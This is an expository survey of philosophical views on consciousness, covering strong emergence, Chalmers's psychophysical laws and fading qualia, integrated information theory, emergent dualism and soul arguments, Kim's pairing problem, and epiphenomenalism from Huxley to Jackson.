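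In 1925 nobody could deduce chemical bonds from general physical laws, as the archangel was supposed to do. Two years later Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied the new quantum mechanics to two hydrogen atoms, using only general laws and the charges and masses of two protons and two electrons. They found that if the electrons have opposite spins, the energy of the pair falls as the atoms approach, reaches a minimum and then rises. The atoms therefore tend to stay near the distance where the energy is lowest, and this is the chemical bond. The first calculations gave about two-thirds of the bond's measured strength, and better approximations to the same equation later matched the measurement without any added law about hydrogen molecules.

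The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that advances like this, not philosophical criticism, ended British emergentism. Hilbert and Sartenaer dispute this history. As early as 1926, Stephen Pepper argued that emergent features must either collapse into physical ones or lead to dualism, and the logical empiricists, who wanted a unified science, thought emergence obscure. Hilbert and Sartenaer found no evidence that people at the time thought quantum mechanics refuted emergentism, and some welcomed it as support. The physicist Niels Bohr, for example, compared life to the quantum of action, and thought that biologists had to take life as a starting point instead of explaining it.

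Hilbert and Sartenaer make a good case about why philosophers lost interest, but they do not contest McLaughlin's claim that chemical and biological properties are not emergent. Quantum mechanics removed the movement's best examples, whether or not it caused the decline.

Strong emergence still has defenders in chemistry, however, mainly for the structure of molecules (Seifert 2022, *Open questions on emergence in chemistry*). Robin Hendry, for example, argues that the quantum description specifies a molecule's structure only with the help of ad hoc assumptions. *The strong emergence of molecular structure* objects that even if the quantum state does not determine what happens next, the chemical structure need not determine it either.

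Chalmers replies more generally that even if the laws of chemistry did not follow from the laws of physics, someone who knew where every atom was at every moment could work out which molecules there were.

### Chalmers's laws

Chalmers's position is close to Broad's, but without Broad's claims about chemistry and biology. On Chalmers's view, brain states fix experiences only by law of nature, so physics needs additional basic laws. Nineteenth-century physicists set a precedent by treating electric charge and its laws as basic after they could not explain electricity and magnetism mechanically.

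As Giannotti explains in *Powerful Qualities for Strongly Emergent Mental Properties*, Chalmers calls this view naturalistic dualism. It is dualist because experience is not physical, and naturalistic because everything still follows from a network of basic properties and laws.

The law can be written as E = F(P), where P is a system's complete physical state, E is its experience, if any, and F is the rule that maps P to E. Because F is a function, the same physical state always goes with the same experience, so supervenience holds, though different physical states may also go with the same experience.

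A physicalist can write the same equation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* calls the search for F the mapping problem. It separates this problem from the question of what consciousness is, so that people who disagree on that question can look for F together. Chalmers also claims that F is a basic law.

A complete F would have to specify three things:

- which systems have experiences, and whether the subject is a whole brain, part of one, or something much simpler;
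- which qualities they experience, such as pain instead of an itch, and how the qualities fit together, since seeing a red circle and a blue square differs from seeing a blue circle and a red square;
- how intense the experience is.

The best-known attempt at a law of intensity is Gustav Fechner's 1860 formula, S = k log(I/I₀). S is the strength of the sensation, I is the strength of the stimulus, I₀ is the weakest stimulus a person can notice, and k is a constant. Each doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount, k log 2, to the sensation. But the law starts from stimuli instead of brain states, and it applies only to creatures that already feel something. It also doesn't explain why pressure feels like pressure and not like warmth. Two more recent proposals come closer to a general F.

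### Organisational invariance

Chalmers proposes that F depends only on how a system is organised. A system's functional organisation is the number of parts it has, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on input from outside. According to his principle of organisational invariance, any system with the same fine-grained organisation as a system that has experiences will have exactly similar experiences, even if it is made of a different material. In symbols, E = G(O(P)), where O(P) is the organisation of the physical state P, and G maps organisations to experiences.

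His main argument is the fading-qualia argument, where "qualia" means the felt qualities of experience. Suppose surgeons replace the neurons in Joe's brain one at a time with silicon chips that respond to signals exactly as the original neurons did. Joe's organisation never changes, so he behaves as he would have without the operation. Suppose also that the principle is false and that a brain made entirely of chips would feel nothing. Then Joe's experience must disappear at some stage.

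Joe's experience might vanish all at once, in which case replacing one neuron among tens of billions would switch off a rich experience. Chalmers thinks a law of nature with such a jump is unlikely. Alternatively, the experience might fade. Halfway through the replacement, Joe might be watching a basketball game among bright red and yellow uniforms and experience only a pale pink. He would sincerely say that the colours were dazzling, and he would be rational and attentive but completely wrong about his own experience. Chalmers finds it more plausible that Joe's experience doesn't fade.

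A companion argument uses a hypothetical case in which a chip circuit produces blue experiences where the neurons produce red ones, and Joe has both circuits and a switch between them. Flipping the switch would change his experience of an apple from red to blue, but he would notice nothing, because his organisation would stay the same.

These arguments are about which laws are likely, since Chalmers agrees that Joe's faded experience can be described without contradiction. A critic could point to people with Anton's syndrome, who are blind after brain damage but insist that they can see. Chalmers can reply that the damage has disturbed how these people form beliefs, whereas Joe's brain works normally. But this reply assumes that anyone whose brain works normally is right about their own experience, which is close to what is in dispute. The argument is weaker still if experience has no effects,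 because Joe would then say the same things whether or not his experience faded.

The principle may also apply to few cases, because a chip that copied everything relevant about a neuron might have to be very like one. Neurons, for example, release chemicals that spread beyond their connections. Even if the principle is true, it shows only that G exists, not which organisations have experiences or what those experiences are like.

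### Integrated information as a law

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory covers all three points on the list. *Emergentist Integrated Information Theory* (Negro, 2022) describes how the theory starts from axioms, which are supposed to state the essential features of every experience. One axiom is that an experience exists for its subject, independently of any outside observer, and another is that it is unified. For each axiom, a postulate states what a physical system must be like to have that feature. The result is a quantity called Φ (phi), which measures how much the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately.

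Integrated information can be calculated in simplified form for the ring of four cells in which each cell copies its left neighbour. The ring's present state fixes its next state with certainty. If the cells are divided into two groups and every signal from the first group to the second is replaced with a coin toss, at least one cell will copy a coin toss instead of its neighbour, however the ring is divided. The probability of the correct next state therefore falls from 1 to ½ or less. The least damaging division loses log₂(1/½) = 1 bit, which is the ring's integrated information. If each cell copied itself instead, the next state would be just as certain, but dividing the cells would lose nothing and the integrated information would be zero. The theory's own measure is more complicated, partly because it also includes how the present state constrains the past.

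If the theory is read as a law, it determines F as follows. A system has experience if its Φ is higher than that of any system that overlaps with it, so a brain region and a larger region around it cannot both be conscious. The value of Φ determines how much consciousness the system has, and the pattern in which its parts affect one another determines the qualities of its experience. All of this depends on the physical network of causes. The circuits of a conventional computer simulating a brain affect one another differently from the parts of the brain, so the computer might have an experience quite unlike the brain's, or none.

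The theory implies that very simple things may be conscious, because the ring of cells has some Φ and atoms and molecules may too. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch accept that this brings them close to panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic and widespread feature of matter.

Proponents of integrated information theory say that consciousness is integrated information, which sounds like an identity theory. Negro takes this to mean only that integrated information can be used to explain and predict experience. On this reading, the theory is compatible with property dualism, the view that experience is a non-physical property of physical things, and a psychophysical law could link integrated information to experience.

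Negro prefers an emergentist reading on which the parts of the system have no experience. He relies on work by Erik Hoel and colleagues, who compared small systems at two scales, for example by treating six elements as three pairs. They found Φ can be higher at the larger scale. Negro compares this to a pigeon that pecks at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson disc, "because it was red" is a better explanation than "because it was crimson", since the pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet disc too. He concludes that the causal powers of the parts fuse into a new power of the whole, which then constrains what the parts do.

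Joe Dewhurst objects that the larger scale is only a way of describing the system. Negro answers that Φ is supposed to identify something that exists from the system's own perspective, as the axioms require, but this will convince only people who already accept the theory. A simpler objection is that Φ is only weakly emergent by Chalmers's definition. Researchers calculate the larger-scale probabilities by averaging the smaller-scale ones, so anyone who knew everything about the parts could work out Φ at both scales. If anything here is strongly emergent, it is the psychophysical law that a system with high Φ feels something.

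### Laws that let experience act

A law might produce experience without giving it any influence on matter. Chalmers distinguishes emergent qualities, which are new basic properties, from emergent behaviour, in which the parts of a complex system behave in ways that the laws for simpler systems do not predict. Either can occur without the other, as three versions of the ring of cells show.

In the first version, the cells copy their left neighbours in every arrangement except 1010, where the ring stands still. Someone who had studied every other arrangement could not predict this exception, so the behaviour is emergent, but nothing in the ring feels anything. Chalmers thinks quantum mechanics may contain a law of this type. On some interpretations, the quantum state of a system changes smoothly except during a measurement, when it jumps. If only certain complex arrangements count as measurements,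 the jump follows a law about whole systems.

In the second version, the ring always obeys the copying rule, but a law gives it a brief feeling whenever it is in the arrangement 1010. This is epiphenomenalism, which faces its own objections. In the third version, the arrangement produces the feeling and the feeling holds the ring still. Interpretations of quantum mechanics in which consciousness causes the quantum jump have this form. Kent's *Toy Models of Top Down Causation* (2020) describes more elaborate models, with probabilistic rules, in which consciousness and matter affect each other. It is a separate question whether known physics allows such laws.

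The philosopher Umut Baysan argues that emergentists cannot have everything they want from the third version. The laws guarantee that every ring in the arrangement 1010 has the feeling, and that everything with the feeling has the power to stand still, so they also guarantee that every ring in that arrangement has the power. Baysan holds that a property confers a power if the laws guarantee that everything with the property has the power. The arrangement therefore confers this power too, and the feeling adds no new power. He concludes that there are two kinds of strong emergence. In causal emergence, the new property has new powers but its physical base does not fix it by law. In epiphenomenal emergence, the base fixes the property by law but the property has no new powers.

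The name "epiphenomenal emergence" is a little misleading, because the emergent property may still have effects, as long as its base has the same powers. Someone who believes that experiences have effects could accept Baysan's argument and add that the base has this power only because it produces the experience. Jessica Wilson similarly counts a power as new if it does not come from the basic physical interactions. Baysan considers this coherent but thinks that tying emergentism to claims about basic interactions makes it more controversial than it needs to be. This is hardly an objection to the view in this section, which is already a claim about basic laws.

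*Power emergentism and the collapse problem* raises the related worry that any supposedly emergent feature already belongs to its base. It argues that emergentists should appeal to explanation instead of powers.

Timothy O'Connor's account centres on new powers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong suggest that events in the base cause the emergent state over time. A brain event would cause an experience a moment later, and the experience could then influence both the brain and later experiences. This may avoid Baysan's conclusion, because the brain's state at that later moment need not guarantee the experience. The experience could therefore have a power that the brain lacks at that moment.

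Giannotti points out that new powers alone do not make a property non-physical. The first version of the ring has a new power but no feeling. He suggests that emergentists should think of properties as "powerful qualities", which have both a qualitative nature and a tendency to produce effects. The way a pain feels and its power to make someone pull a hand away would then belong to one property.

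### How particles might produce experience together

None of these laws explains how billions of particles could produce one experience. Woodward, in *Explaining the Ontological Emergence of Consciousness*, suggests that the particles do so through a collective power. Several people can lift a car because each can support part of its weight. They can also form a club, but none of them has the power to form part of a club. Woodward thinks particles have a power of this second kind, which they can exercise only together. The psychophysical law would then describe when they exercise it and what results.

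The collaboration problem is how the particles coordinate. They don't talk to one another or share an intention, as people do when they form a club. Woodward's tentative answer is quantum entanglement, which lets particles act as one even when they are far apart. If this fails, he says, emergentists will have to assume that some unknown relation coordinates the particles instead. Entanglement in the brain is a controversial basis for consciousness, and it could not be enough by itself, since particles are also entangled in systems that presumably feel nothing.

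The threshold problem is to specify which systems the law makes conscious. If the law requires only a feedback loop, a toilet cistern is conscious, because its float closes the valve as the water rises. If the law requires a cortex and a thalamus connected as ours are, it is suspiciously specific. Woodward expects a basic power to operate under simple conditions, and he thinks evolution would have been unlikely to produce very peculiar ones.

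Woodward's own proposal draws on the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella, who noticed that the brain resolves some conflicts unconsciously and others in consciousness. When a ventriloquist's voice and the dummy's lips are in slightly different places, the brain corrects the mismatch before the audience is aware of it. But someone carrying a hot plate to the table consciously feels the urges both to drop it and to hold on. He suggests that experience arises in systems that work like a central nervous system and have separate subsystems that can push behaviour in conflicting directions.

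Woodward admits that he doesn't know how many such subsystems are necessary, though he says two or three would be a tidy answer and fourteen would not. He is also unsure what counts as processing a signal. Integrated information theory, by contrast, gives an exact quantity, but that quantity may be above zero in a molecule. Woodward's condition excludes molecules and probably cisterns, but its terms are hard to imagine in a basic law.

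A further problem led Woodward to change the account. The same kind of experience can go with different physical processes, for example in stroke patients whose brains have reorganised. A law that led directly from particles to particular experiences would need a long list of alternative processes. He therefore proposes that the particles jointly produce a subject, which produces its own experiences in response to brain activity and can influence what the body does. This version has two new powers, one belonging to the particles and one to the subject. Woodward thinks that the subject consists of matter but is also a basic individual, more than a collection of particles. He acknowledges that this is not far from the view that the brain produces a soul.

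## The view that experience belongs to a soul

Woodward's subject is a basic individual, but it still consists of matter. Substance dualists hold instead that the subject that feels a pinprick is an immaterial soul, and that a human being either has a soul or is one. Their best arguments concern the unity of experience at a moment and the identity of a person over time.

### The unity of experience

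Suppose you feel a pinprick and hear a bell together. If Ann felt the prick and Ben heard the bell, nobody would have both experiences, however close they stood. Hasker (2021) argues in *Creation, bugs, and emergence* that the parts of a brain are in the same position as Ann and Ben, because a complex conscious state cannot be spread among the parts of a complex object.

The argument works by elimination. If the brain feels the prick and hears the bell, one part of it might have the whole experience. But no single neuron looks suited to this, and a neuron has parts too, so the same problem would arise inside it. Different parts might instead have different pieces of the experience, but then, as with Ann and Ben, nothing has the pieces together. The remaining possibility is that the whole brain has the experience although no part has any piece of it. Closer to Truth's *Hasker's Unified Experience,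 Conscious Self, Causal Mind Requires a Brain-Generated Nonphysical Substance* explains that Hasker rejects this because he thinks whatever a complex object such as a television or a computer does consists of contributions from its parts. A television shows a face because each point on the screen lights up in a certain colour. Hasker sees no way to divide the experience of the prick and the bell into such contributions, so he concludes that its subject has no parts.

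*Consciousness and the Existence of God* (Moreland 2008) quotes Leibniz, who imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. Visitors would find pieces pushing against one another, but nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that we should look for perception in something simple, not in a machine.

A physicalist can defend the possibility that Hasker rejects. A neuron's contribution to an experience need not be a small experience, just as a bricklayer contributes to a house without building a small house. On global workspace theory, for example, having the prick and the bell in one experience means that both signals are available together to the systems for speech, memory and planning. Many neurons can jointly make them available. The argument does show that an experience is not a collection of smaller experiences, but few physicalists think it is. Hasker could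 still ask why joint availability should feel like anything, but the same question arises for a single pain, so it doesn't depend on unity.

People who believe in psychophysical laws can also resist the argument by saying that a basic law gives one experience to the brain as a whole. To answer them, Hasker has to deny that a thing with parts could have a basic property of its own, and his account of the soul makes this harder. *Against Emergent Dualism* (Rickabaugh, 2018) collects passages in which Hasker says that the subject of experience cannot be divided, and others in which he says that it could divide if the organism did, with split-brain operations as a partial example. If a soul that could divide can have one unified experience, it is less clear why a brain could not.

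### Alexandra's two successors

The philosopher Richard Swinburne's main argument for the soul starts from an operation sometimes used to treat severe epilepsy, in which surgeons remove one of the brain's two hemispheres. He writes on OUPblog that the patient's memories and character stay largely the same whichever hemisphere is removed. He then imagines that surgeons remove both hemispheres from a woman called Alexandra. They connect the left one to the brain of Alex and the right one to the brain of Sandra, having already removed Alex's and Sandra's own hemispheres. Both patients would probably wake up claiming to be Alexandra.

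Alex and Sandra can't both be Alexandra, because they are two people who will live different lives. In ThinkND's *I am My Soul*, a lecture at the University of Notre Dame, Swinburne lists three possible outcomes: Alexandra is now Alex, she is now Sandra, or she no longer exists. He thinks one of these must be true, even though nobody could find out which by examining the survivors' brains, memories and characters.

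To argue from this to the existence of a soul, Swinburne relies on the principle that the parts of a thing, with their arrangement and history, determine which thing it is. For example, there could not have been a different car in the same parking space with all the same parts, arrangement and history. If people had only physical parts, the facts about Alex's brain and body would likewise determine whether Alex is Alexandra. Swinburne thinks they don't, so he concludes that a person has a further part, which is not physical and cannot be divided, and that Alexandra goes where this part goes.

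Many philosophers deny that one of the three outcomes must be true. If a carpenter replaces three of a table's four legs, there may be no definite answer to whether it is the same table. Harold Noonan thinks that "same person" can be indefinite in this way, and Derek Parfit thought that Alexandra could survive to some degree in both patients.

Swinburne answers with two additions to the story, both in the extract that accompanies The Philosophers' Magazine's *Summary of Are We Bodies or Souls?*. In one, the surgeon tells Alexandra that he will kill one of the two patients afterwards, and lets her choose which. She wants to live, and Swinburne says her choice could surely make a difference to whether she does. In the other, Alexandra knows that Alex will win a million dollars and that kidnappers will torture Sandra. If she partly survives as each of them, she should expect a future that is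 partly pleasant and partly terrible. But nobody will have that future, because Alex will get the money without being tortured and Sandra will only suffer.

Hasker believes in souls, but he doesn't accept this argument for them. In *Swinburne's Are We Bodies or Souls?* (2021), he points out that "surely" only repeats what Swinburne's opponents deny. He imagines a creature called Tubby, who thinks and feels as people do and expects to split in half. Each half will remember Tubby's life and carry it on. If Tubby learned that one half would soon die, he would be sorry but comforted that his life would continue in the other. Alexandra could think of her operation in the same way. She could look forward to Alex's money and dread Sandra's torture, because her life continues in both, without expecting any one person to have both experiences.

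Swinburne's own answer also has odd consequences. If Alexandra's soul goes to Sandra, Alex will either feel nothing or have another soul, with vivid memories of a life that this soul never lived. Parfit also imagined a series of cases in which surgeons replace one per cent of a person's neurons, then two per cent, and so on. If survival is all or nothing, then at some point in the series, replacing one more neuron must result in a different person. Swinburne accepts this, and compares it to the butterfly in chaos theory whose wings cause a distant hurricane. The comparison doesn't help much, because ordinary laws of air flow connect the butterfly to the hurricane step by step, and he describes no such steps between a neuron and a change of soul.

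The argument also relies on claims about possibility. Olson (2018), in *Swinburne's brain transplants*, objects that Swinburne has not established these claims and could not do so by his method. The example will still seem compelling to anyone who finds it obvious that survival is all or nothing. But Hasker's reply shows that one can give up this conviction without contradiction, so the example can't prove that people have souls.

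### Created souls and produced souls

Traditional dualists believe that God creates each soul and joins it to a body. Descartes thought that only human beings had souls. He argued that if animals could think as we do, they would have immortal souls, which he found hard to believe of oysters and sponges. But if a dog feels pain, and if the argument from unity is sound, a dog needs a soul too. Hasker thinks that wasps probably do as well. On the traditional view, God would then have to create a new soul for every wasp. No conscious species could reproduce without a miracle, and souls could not evolve along with bodies.

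Hasker's alternative is emergent dualism, the view that a working brain and nervous system produce the soul and keep it in existence. In an interview in *Life After Death* (Hasker and Ten Elshof, 2013), he compares the soul to the field of an electromagnet, which is not a piece of metal but exists because a current flows through the wire. The field normally disappears when the current is switched off, and an animal's soul likewise ends when its body dies. Hasker adds that a physicist has proved that a strong enough field could outlast its magnet, and he thinks God could similarly keep a human soul in existence after death. The comparison is limited because the laws of physics specify what field a given current will produce but don't cover souls.

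Hasker thinks that souls emerge according to laws. He says there must be laws that state the circumstances in which a new power emerges, although the only evidence for them comes from cases in which the power has already emerged. These are Broad's trans-ordinal laws, applied to a new thing as well as to new properties. Rickabaugh quotes Hasker's remark that the emerging powers must be "already implicit in the physical 'stuff'", because otherwise their appearance would be magic. So if two embryos developed in exactly the same way, both would acquire souls at the same stage. But Hasker also believes that the soul, once it exists, makes free choices that nothing determines.

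Swinburne has moved towards this view. He now holds that the development of a foetus causes a soul to exist, and he guesses that human consciousness begins around the seventh month of pregnancy. It could be a law of nature that every human foetus causes a soul at a certain stage. But Swinburne also thinks that any of infinitely many souls could have lived exactly the life that Alexandra lived. If so, no law could determine that this foetus would get her soul instead of another, so he believes that God must decide which soul it gets. Hasker thinks God has nothing to decide, because a soul is the particular soul it is by virtue of coming from a certain brain at a certain time. Any soul that came from that brain at that time would have been the same one.

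Emergent dualism also has problems. Rickabaugh imagines God assembling a brain one particle at a time. The soul appears only when the last particle is added, and it seems implausible that one particle could do so much. Defenders can say that the last particle completes an arrangement, as the last digit completes a telephone number. Rickabaugh replies that the single particle still makes all the difference. That is true, but it is also true of any law with a sharp threshold, whether the law produces a soul or only a feeling.

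He also argues that the theory yields too many souls. A brain missing one atom is still enough to produce a soul, and a normal brain contains billions of such overlapping systems. Dean Zimmerman, another emergent dualist, suggests that they all produce the same soul, though each would be enough on its own. Hershenov objects that this still leaves more souls than we want. A better defence might be a law that selects one of the overlapping systems, as integrated information theory selects the one with the highest Φ.

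Rickabaugh's most serious objection uses the argument from unity against Hasker. If billions of particles can't have one experience, it is hard to see how they could produce one partless subject. Hasker can answer that a cause need not resemble its effect, so a thing with parts might produce something without any. But once he allows a basic law by which many particles produce one subject, his opponents can propose a basic law by which many particles produce one experience, which would give them the unity without a soul.

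### Broad's objections

Broad raised three objections to the vitalists' entelechies, and they apply differently to a soul that is supposed to feel.

One objection is that nobody has ever isolated an entelechy. Chemists sometimes used an element in explanations before they could isolate it, but they had already isolated many others, so they knew what kind of thing they were looking for. A vitalist might say that nobody could perceive an isolated entelechy. Broad replied that this might be true but was "certainly very unfortunate", like the claim that a medium's powers work only in the dark among sympathetic spectators.

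This objection is weaker against a conscious soul. Vitalists introduced entelechies to explain how bodies behave, so if something else explained the behaviour, there was no reason left to believe in entelechies. A person in pain knows that somebody is in pain, and does not introduce that subject as a hypothesis. But this knowledge does not establish that the subject is immaterial, so an immaterial soul is still a hypothesis, as the entelechy was.

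Broad also observed that chemists can move a group of atoms from one compound to another and watch the properties change. The methyl group, CH₃, can't exist on its own for long, but chemists know what it contributes because they can add it to a molecule or take it away. Nobody can pass an entelechy from a living man to a corpse and see the man die and the corpse come to life. Nobody can do this with a soul either. Hasker could say that we should expect this, since nobody can take the field off one magnet and put it on a piece of wood. But the objection still weakens his case, because if a soul always comes with a suitable brain and never without one, moving souls around can't show that the soul has the experience and the brain does not. Swinburne's transplant can't show this either, since by his own account no one could tell where the soul had gone.

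Broad's remaining objection is that entelechies may not be in space at all, which makes it hard to understand how one could combine with a material structure to form a living body. A dualist can reply that a soul and a body only act on each other and don't form a compound as silver and chlorine do. But the dualist must then explain how something with no location can act on one body in particular. Broad thought his objections made entelechies "unsatisfactory, though not impossible", and the first two seem to justify the same verdict on the soul. Kim drew a stronger conclusion from the difficulty about space.

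### The pairing problem

If two guns go off at the same moment and a person falls dead, the path of the bullet shows which gun was responsible. Spackman (2013) describes how Kim uses a case like this to raise a problem for souls. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a soul that is not in space. At noon, both souls decide to raise the left arm, and Ann's and Ben's left arms go up. There is no path from either soul to either arm, and neither soul is nearer to one arm than to the other. The decisions are exactly alike, so they don't explain why Ann's soul moved Ann's arm and not Ben's.

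It is circular to say that Ann's soul moved that arm because the arm is part of Ann's body. As Biola University's *Why Does My Soul Act on My Particular Body* points out in setting out the problem, the body is hers only because her soul acts on it and feels what happens to it. The same difficulty arises when the body affects the soul. If pins prick Ann's and Ben's left hands at once, something must make one injury hurt Ann and the other hurt Ben.

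Kim concluded that causes and effects must stand in some spatial relation, and that souls outside space could not cause anything physical. One reply is that Ann's soul has a basic power to move this body and no other. This is not contradictory, and a dualist can ask why every cause must be spatially related to its effect, as a bullet is to what it hits. But laws of nature normally cover kinds of things, such as all electrons, rather than what one particular electron does to one particular proton. Each person's soul would have its own power of this sort as a separate brute fact, so this reply makes the soul much less lawful than Hasker wants.

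Another reply is to put souls in space. Closer to Truth's *Emergent Dualism* reports that Hasker and Zimmerman both allow a soul to be located in the parts of the brain it interacts with. Ann's soul would then act on Ann's arm because it is in Ann's head. This works unless two souls can be in the same place, because location would then not distinguish them. The reply also weakens the traditional case for dualism. Dilley (2003), in *A Critique of Emergent Dualism*, complains that Hasker's self has a location and energy, whereas the historic arguments separated mind from body because minds were supposed to lack such features.

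Hasker's theory suggests a further answer to the pairing problem, that each soul belongs to the brain that produced it. This doesn't solve the problem if souls have no location. Suppose that two foetuses reach the right stage at the same instant and two souls begin to exist. Production is a kind of causation, so Kim could ask what makes one of the souls the product of this brain and not the other. Hasker can reply that coming from this brain is part of what makes a soul the soul it is, so the souls don't need to be matched to brains after they exist. That is a good answer about which soul is which, but it assumes that a brain can produce something non-spatial, which Kim denies. If the soul begins and stays where its brain is, as Hasker holds, the connection is much easier to understand and the pairing problem is much less serious. Hasker also believes that the brain goes on sustaining the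 soul, which gives him a reason to expect that the two will continue to interact.

### An argument for God

Moreland thinks that experience is evidence for God. He argues that if there is consciousness that does not reduce to anything physical, or if it is regularly correlated with physical states, then this is evidence that God exists. The argument doesn't need souls, because experiences that are non-physical properties of brains would be enough.

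Moreland takes naturalists to trust scientific ways of knowing above others, explain how everything came about through physical causes, and believe only in things that resemble those in physics. If the history of the universe consists of particles forming new arrangements, he argues, we should expect new arrangements and not a wholly new kind of thing such as the feeling of pain. Theists don't have to explain how consciousness came from things that have none, because they believe a conscious mind came first. Moreland concludes that a consistent naturalist should hold that everything is physical, and that naturalists who accept irreducible experience carry a heavy burden of proof.

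Some naturalists accept the first option and deny that experience is irreducible. According to Moreland, they say that science has made dualism untenable. He answers that the central issues are philosophical and that science gives virtually no support to the claim that everything is physical. He also suggests that physicalism is popular mainly because people fear God, but such fear would not be evidence against physicalism.

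Naturalists can instead follow Chalmers and accept irreducible experience together with basic psychophysical laws. Moreland would say that these laws are strange in a naturalist's world. But theists also accept something basic, since they don't explain God's consciousness by anything simpler. God's existence also doesn't explain why one brain state goes with pain and another with an itch, unless we know why God would prefer that arrangement. The argument has some force against naturalists who insist that everything must have grown out of physics, but much less against those who only insist that everything, including experience, follows laws.

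## The view that experience is uncaused or causes nothing

Experience could follow laws and still cause nothing, as epiphenomenalists believe. They are the best-known defenders of an acausal view, but the other two senses of "acausal" have defenders too.

### Experience without effects

The biologist T. H. Huxley gave epiphenomenalism its classic statement in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874). When a pin pricks us, a change in the nervous system comes just before the pain, and Huxley thought we have as much reason to call that change the cause of the pain as we have to call any event the cause of another. He saw no evidence that consciousness causes changes in the nervous system. Frogs that had lost part of the brain to surgery still hopped and swam, and he took this to show that a frog moves as well without consciousness as with it. He concluded that an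 animal's consciousness has no more influence on its body than a steam-whistle has on the engine. He thought that people were "conscious automata" too, and that the feeling of willing an act is only a sign of the brain state that causes the act.

The frogs are weak evidence that consciousness causes nothing. Huxley had to assume that they felt nothing after the operation. Even if he was right, consciousness might contribute to a frog's movements when the frog is conscious, just as a person who can cross a room in the dark may still use a lamp.

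Huxley's view is consistent with both causal laws and souls. He placed people in an unbroken series of causes and effects. If animals have souls, he wrote, the soul is like the bell of a clock, and consciousness is like the sound the bell makes when the works strike it.

Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, held that the felt qualities of experience make no difference to the physical world, but allowed that they might affect other mental states. Robinson (2019), in *Notes to Epiphenomenalism*, distinguishes this view from the broader claim that mental events have no effects at all, but thinks the arguments about the two differ only trivially.

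Jackson argues that a brain process could produce both the pain of a pinprick and the "ouch" that follows, although it seems obvious that the pain causes the "ouch". He compares this to a Western in which an image of Lee Marvin's fist moves across the screen and an image of John Wayne's head then moves the same way. The fist seems to move the head, but the film and projector produce both images.

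Another objection is that experience would not have evolved if it were useless. Jackson answers that useless features can come with useful ones. A polar bear's heavy coat slows it down, but the bear needs a warm coat, and warm coats are heavy. Experience could similarly be a by-product of brain processes that help animals survive.

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) accepts causal closure and denies that experience is physical, which seems to imply that experience has no effects. He does not call himself an epiphenomenalist, because he thinks we need better theories of causation and experience before we can say whether experience has effects. But he accepts that experience is irrelevant to explaining behaviour, because any such explanation still works without it.

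Chalmers argues that views on which a non-physical mind acts on the brain have the same problem. The neuroscientist John Eccles proposed that units of mind called "psychons" influence processes in the brain. Chalmers points out that someone could describe how psychons affect the brain without mentioning that they feel anything. This doesn't show that the feeling has no effect, because a description can leave out a cause. For example, a chart of who shoves whom in a crowd can omit anger even if people are shoving because they are angry.

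### Why injuries hurt

William James's objection to epiphenomenalism starts from the fact that burns, hunger and suffocation feel bad, while food and rest feel good. If feelings affect behaviour, natural selection can explain this, because an animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and die within minutes. If feelings have no effects, selection can't favour animals for having feelings that suit their needs, and James saw no reason why being burned should not feel pleasant.

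Jackson's polar bear seems to answer this, because pain could be a by-product of the brain state that makes animals avoid fire. But Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, points out that James knew about by-products. James thought the extreme fear of heights was one, since it varies greatly from person to person and does more harm than good. By contrast, according to Klein, nearly everyone ranks pains linked to survival in a similar order, finding a gallstone worse to pass than chapped lips are to have, and a broken limb worse than a pulled hair. Biologists treat this kind of complex order as a sign of selection even when they don't know what a feature is for. For example, they long believed that the pecten, an elaborate structure in birds' eyes, was an adaptation, although they had no good explanation of its function.

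An epiphenomenalist can answer that the order of our pains comes from the brain. A brain that ranks injuries by severity helps an animal survive. If a simple law makes pain stronger when the brain's alarm is stronger, the pains will have the same ranking. James can still ask why greater alarm feels worse and not better.

Mørch's *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers* treats James's argument as an inference to the best explanation. If feelings do nothing, they were at least as likely to fit our needs badly as to fit them well, so the fit would be a coincidence. Some people explain why the universe allows life by supposing that there are many universes and that we can only find ourselves in one where life is possible. Mørch points out that this kind of explanation would not work here, because creatures in a universe where burning felt delightful would still be around to notice it.

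However, views on which feelings have effects may need the same luck. Suppose there are only two feelings, pain and pleasure, and two behaviours, avoiding things and seeking them. On epiphenomenalism, a law could link pain to the brain state that makes animals avoid things or to the one that makes them seek things, and only the first would give the fit we observe. If feelings act on the body, a law could likewise make pain cause either avoidance or seeking. If pain caused seeking, selection would favour animals that felt pain at the sight of food. So on either view, only one of the two possible laws gives the observed fit.

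Robinson, in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, attributes this point about laws to Joseph Corabi. Mørch adds that physicalists have a similar problem, because they must suppose that pain is identical to a state that causes avoidance and not to some other state.

Mørch proposes that pain makes people and animals avoid things because of how it feels. On this view, no law could have made pain attractive, and selection explains the rest. This explains the fit better, but it requires a necessary connection between a feeling and its effects, which many philosophers reject. James's argument is therefore strongest for people who already think that pain, by its nature, could not have made animals seek it. Kent goes further and infers from the same fit that physics needs new laws.

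### Why people talk about experience

People say that they are conscious and that consciousness is baffling. The argument for illusionism relied on the fact that such statements are physical events, which is also a problem for epiphenomenalists. If experience has no physical effects, then people's experiences play no part in causing what they say about experience.

Chalmers calls a closely related puzzle the paradox of phenomenal judgment. He accepts that the brain's processing of visual information can explain why someone reaches for a book, without reference to how the book looks to them. He is more worried that remarks about experience itself, such as "sensations are mysterious", can be explained the same way. He imagines a zombie twin, a physical duplicate of himself who feels nothing. The twin writes chapters about the mysteries of consciousness, and whatever explains the twin's writing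 also explains Chalmers's own. Chalmers thinks an adequate theory has to face this puzzle, but he doesn't think it is obviously fatal.

This kind of problem helped to change Jackson's mind. In 1982 he had argued that one effect of a cause can be evidence of another. If The Times reports that Spurs won a football match, that is good evidence that The Telegraph does too. Neither report causes the other, but the match causes both. A person's behaviour could likewise be evidence of pain, because the same brain process causes both.

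But in *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson points out that we know how newspaper reports are related only because newspapers affect us. He now holds that opinions about sensations should not go beyond what the best theory of the causes of those opinions requires. Since he thinks these causes are purely physical, he no longer believes that experience has non-physical qualities.

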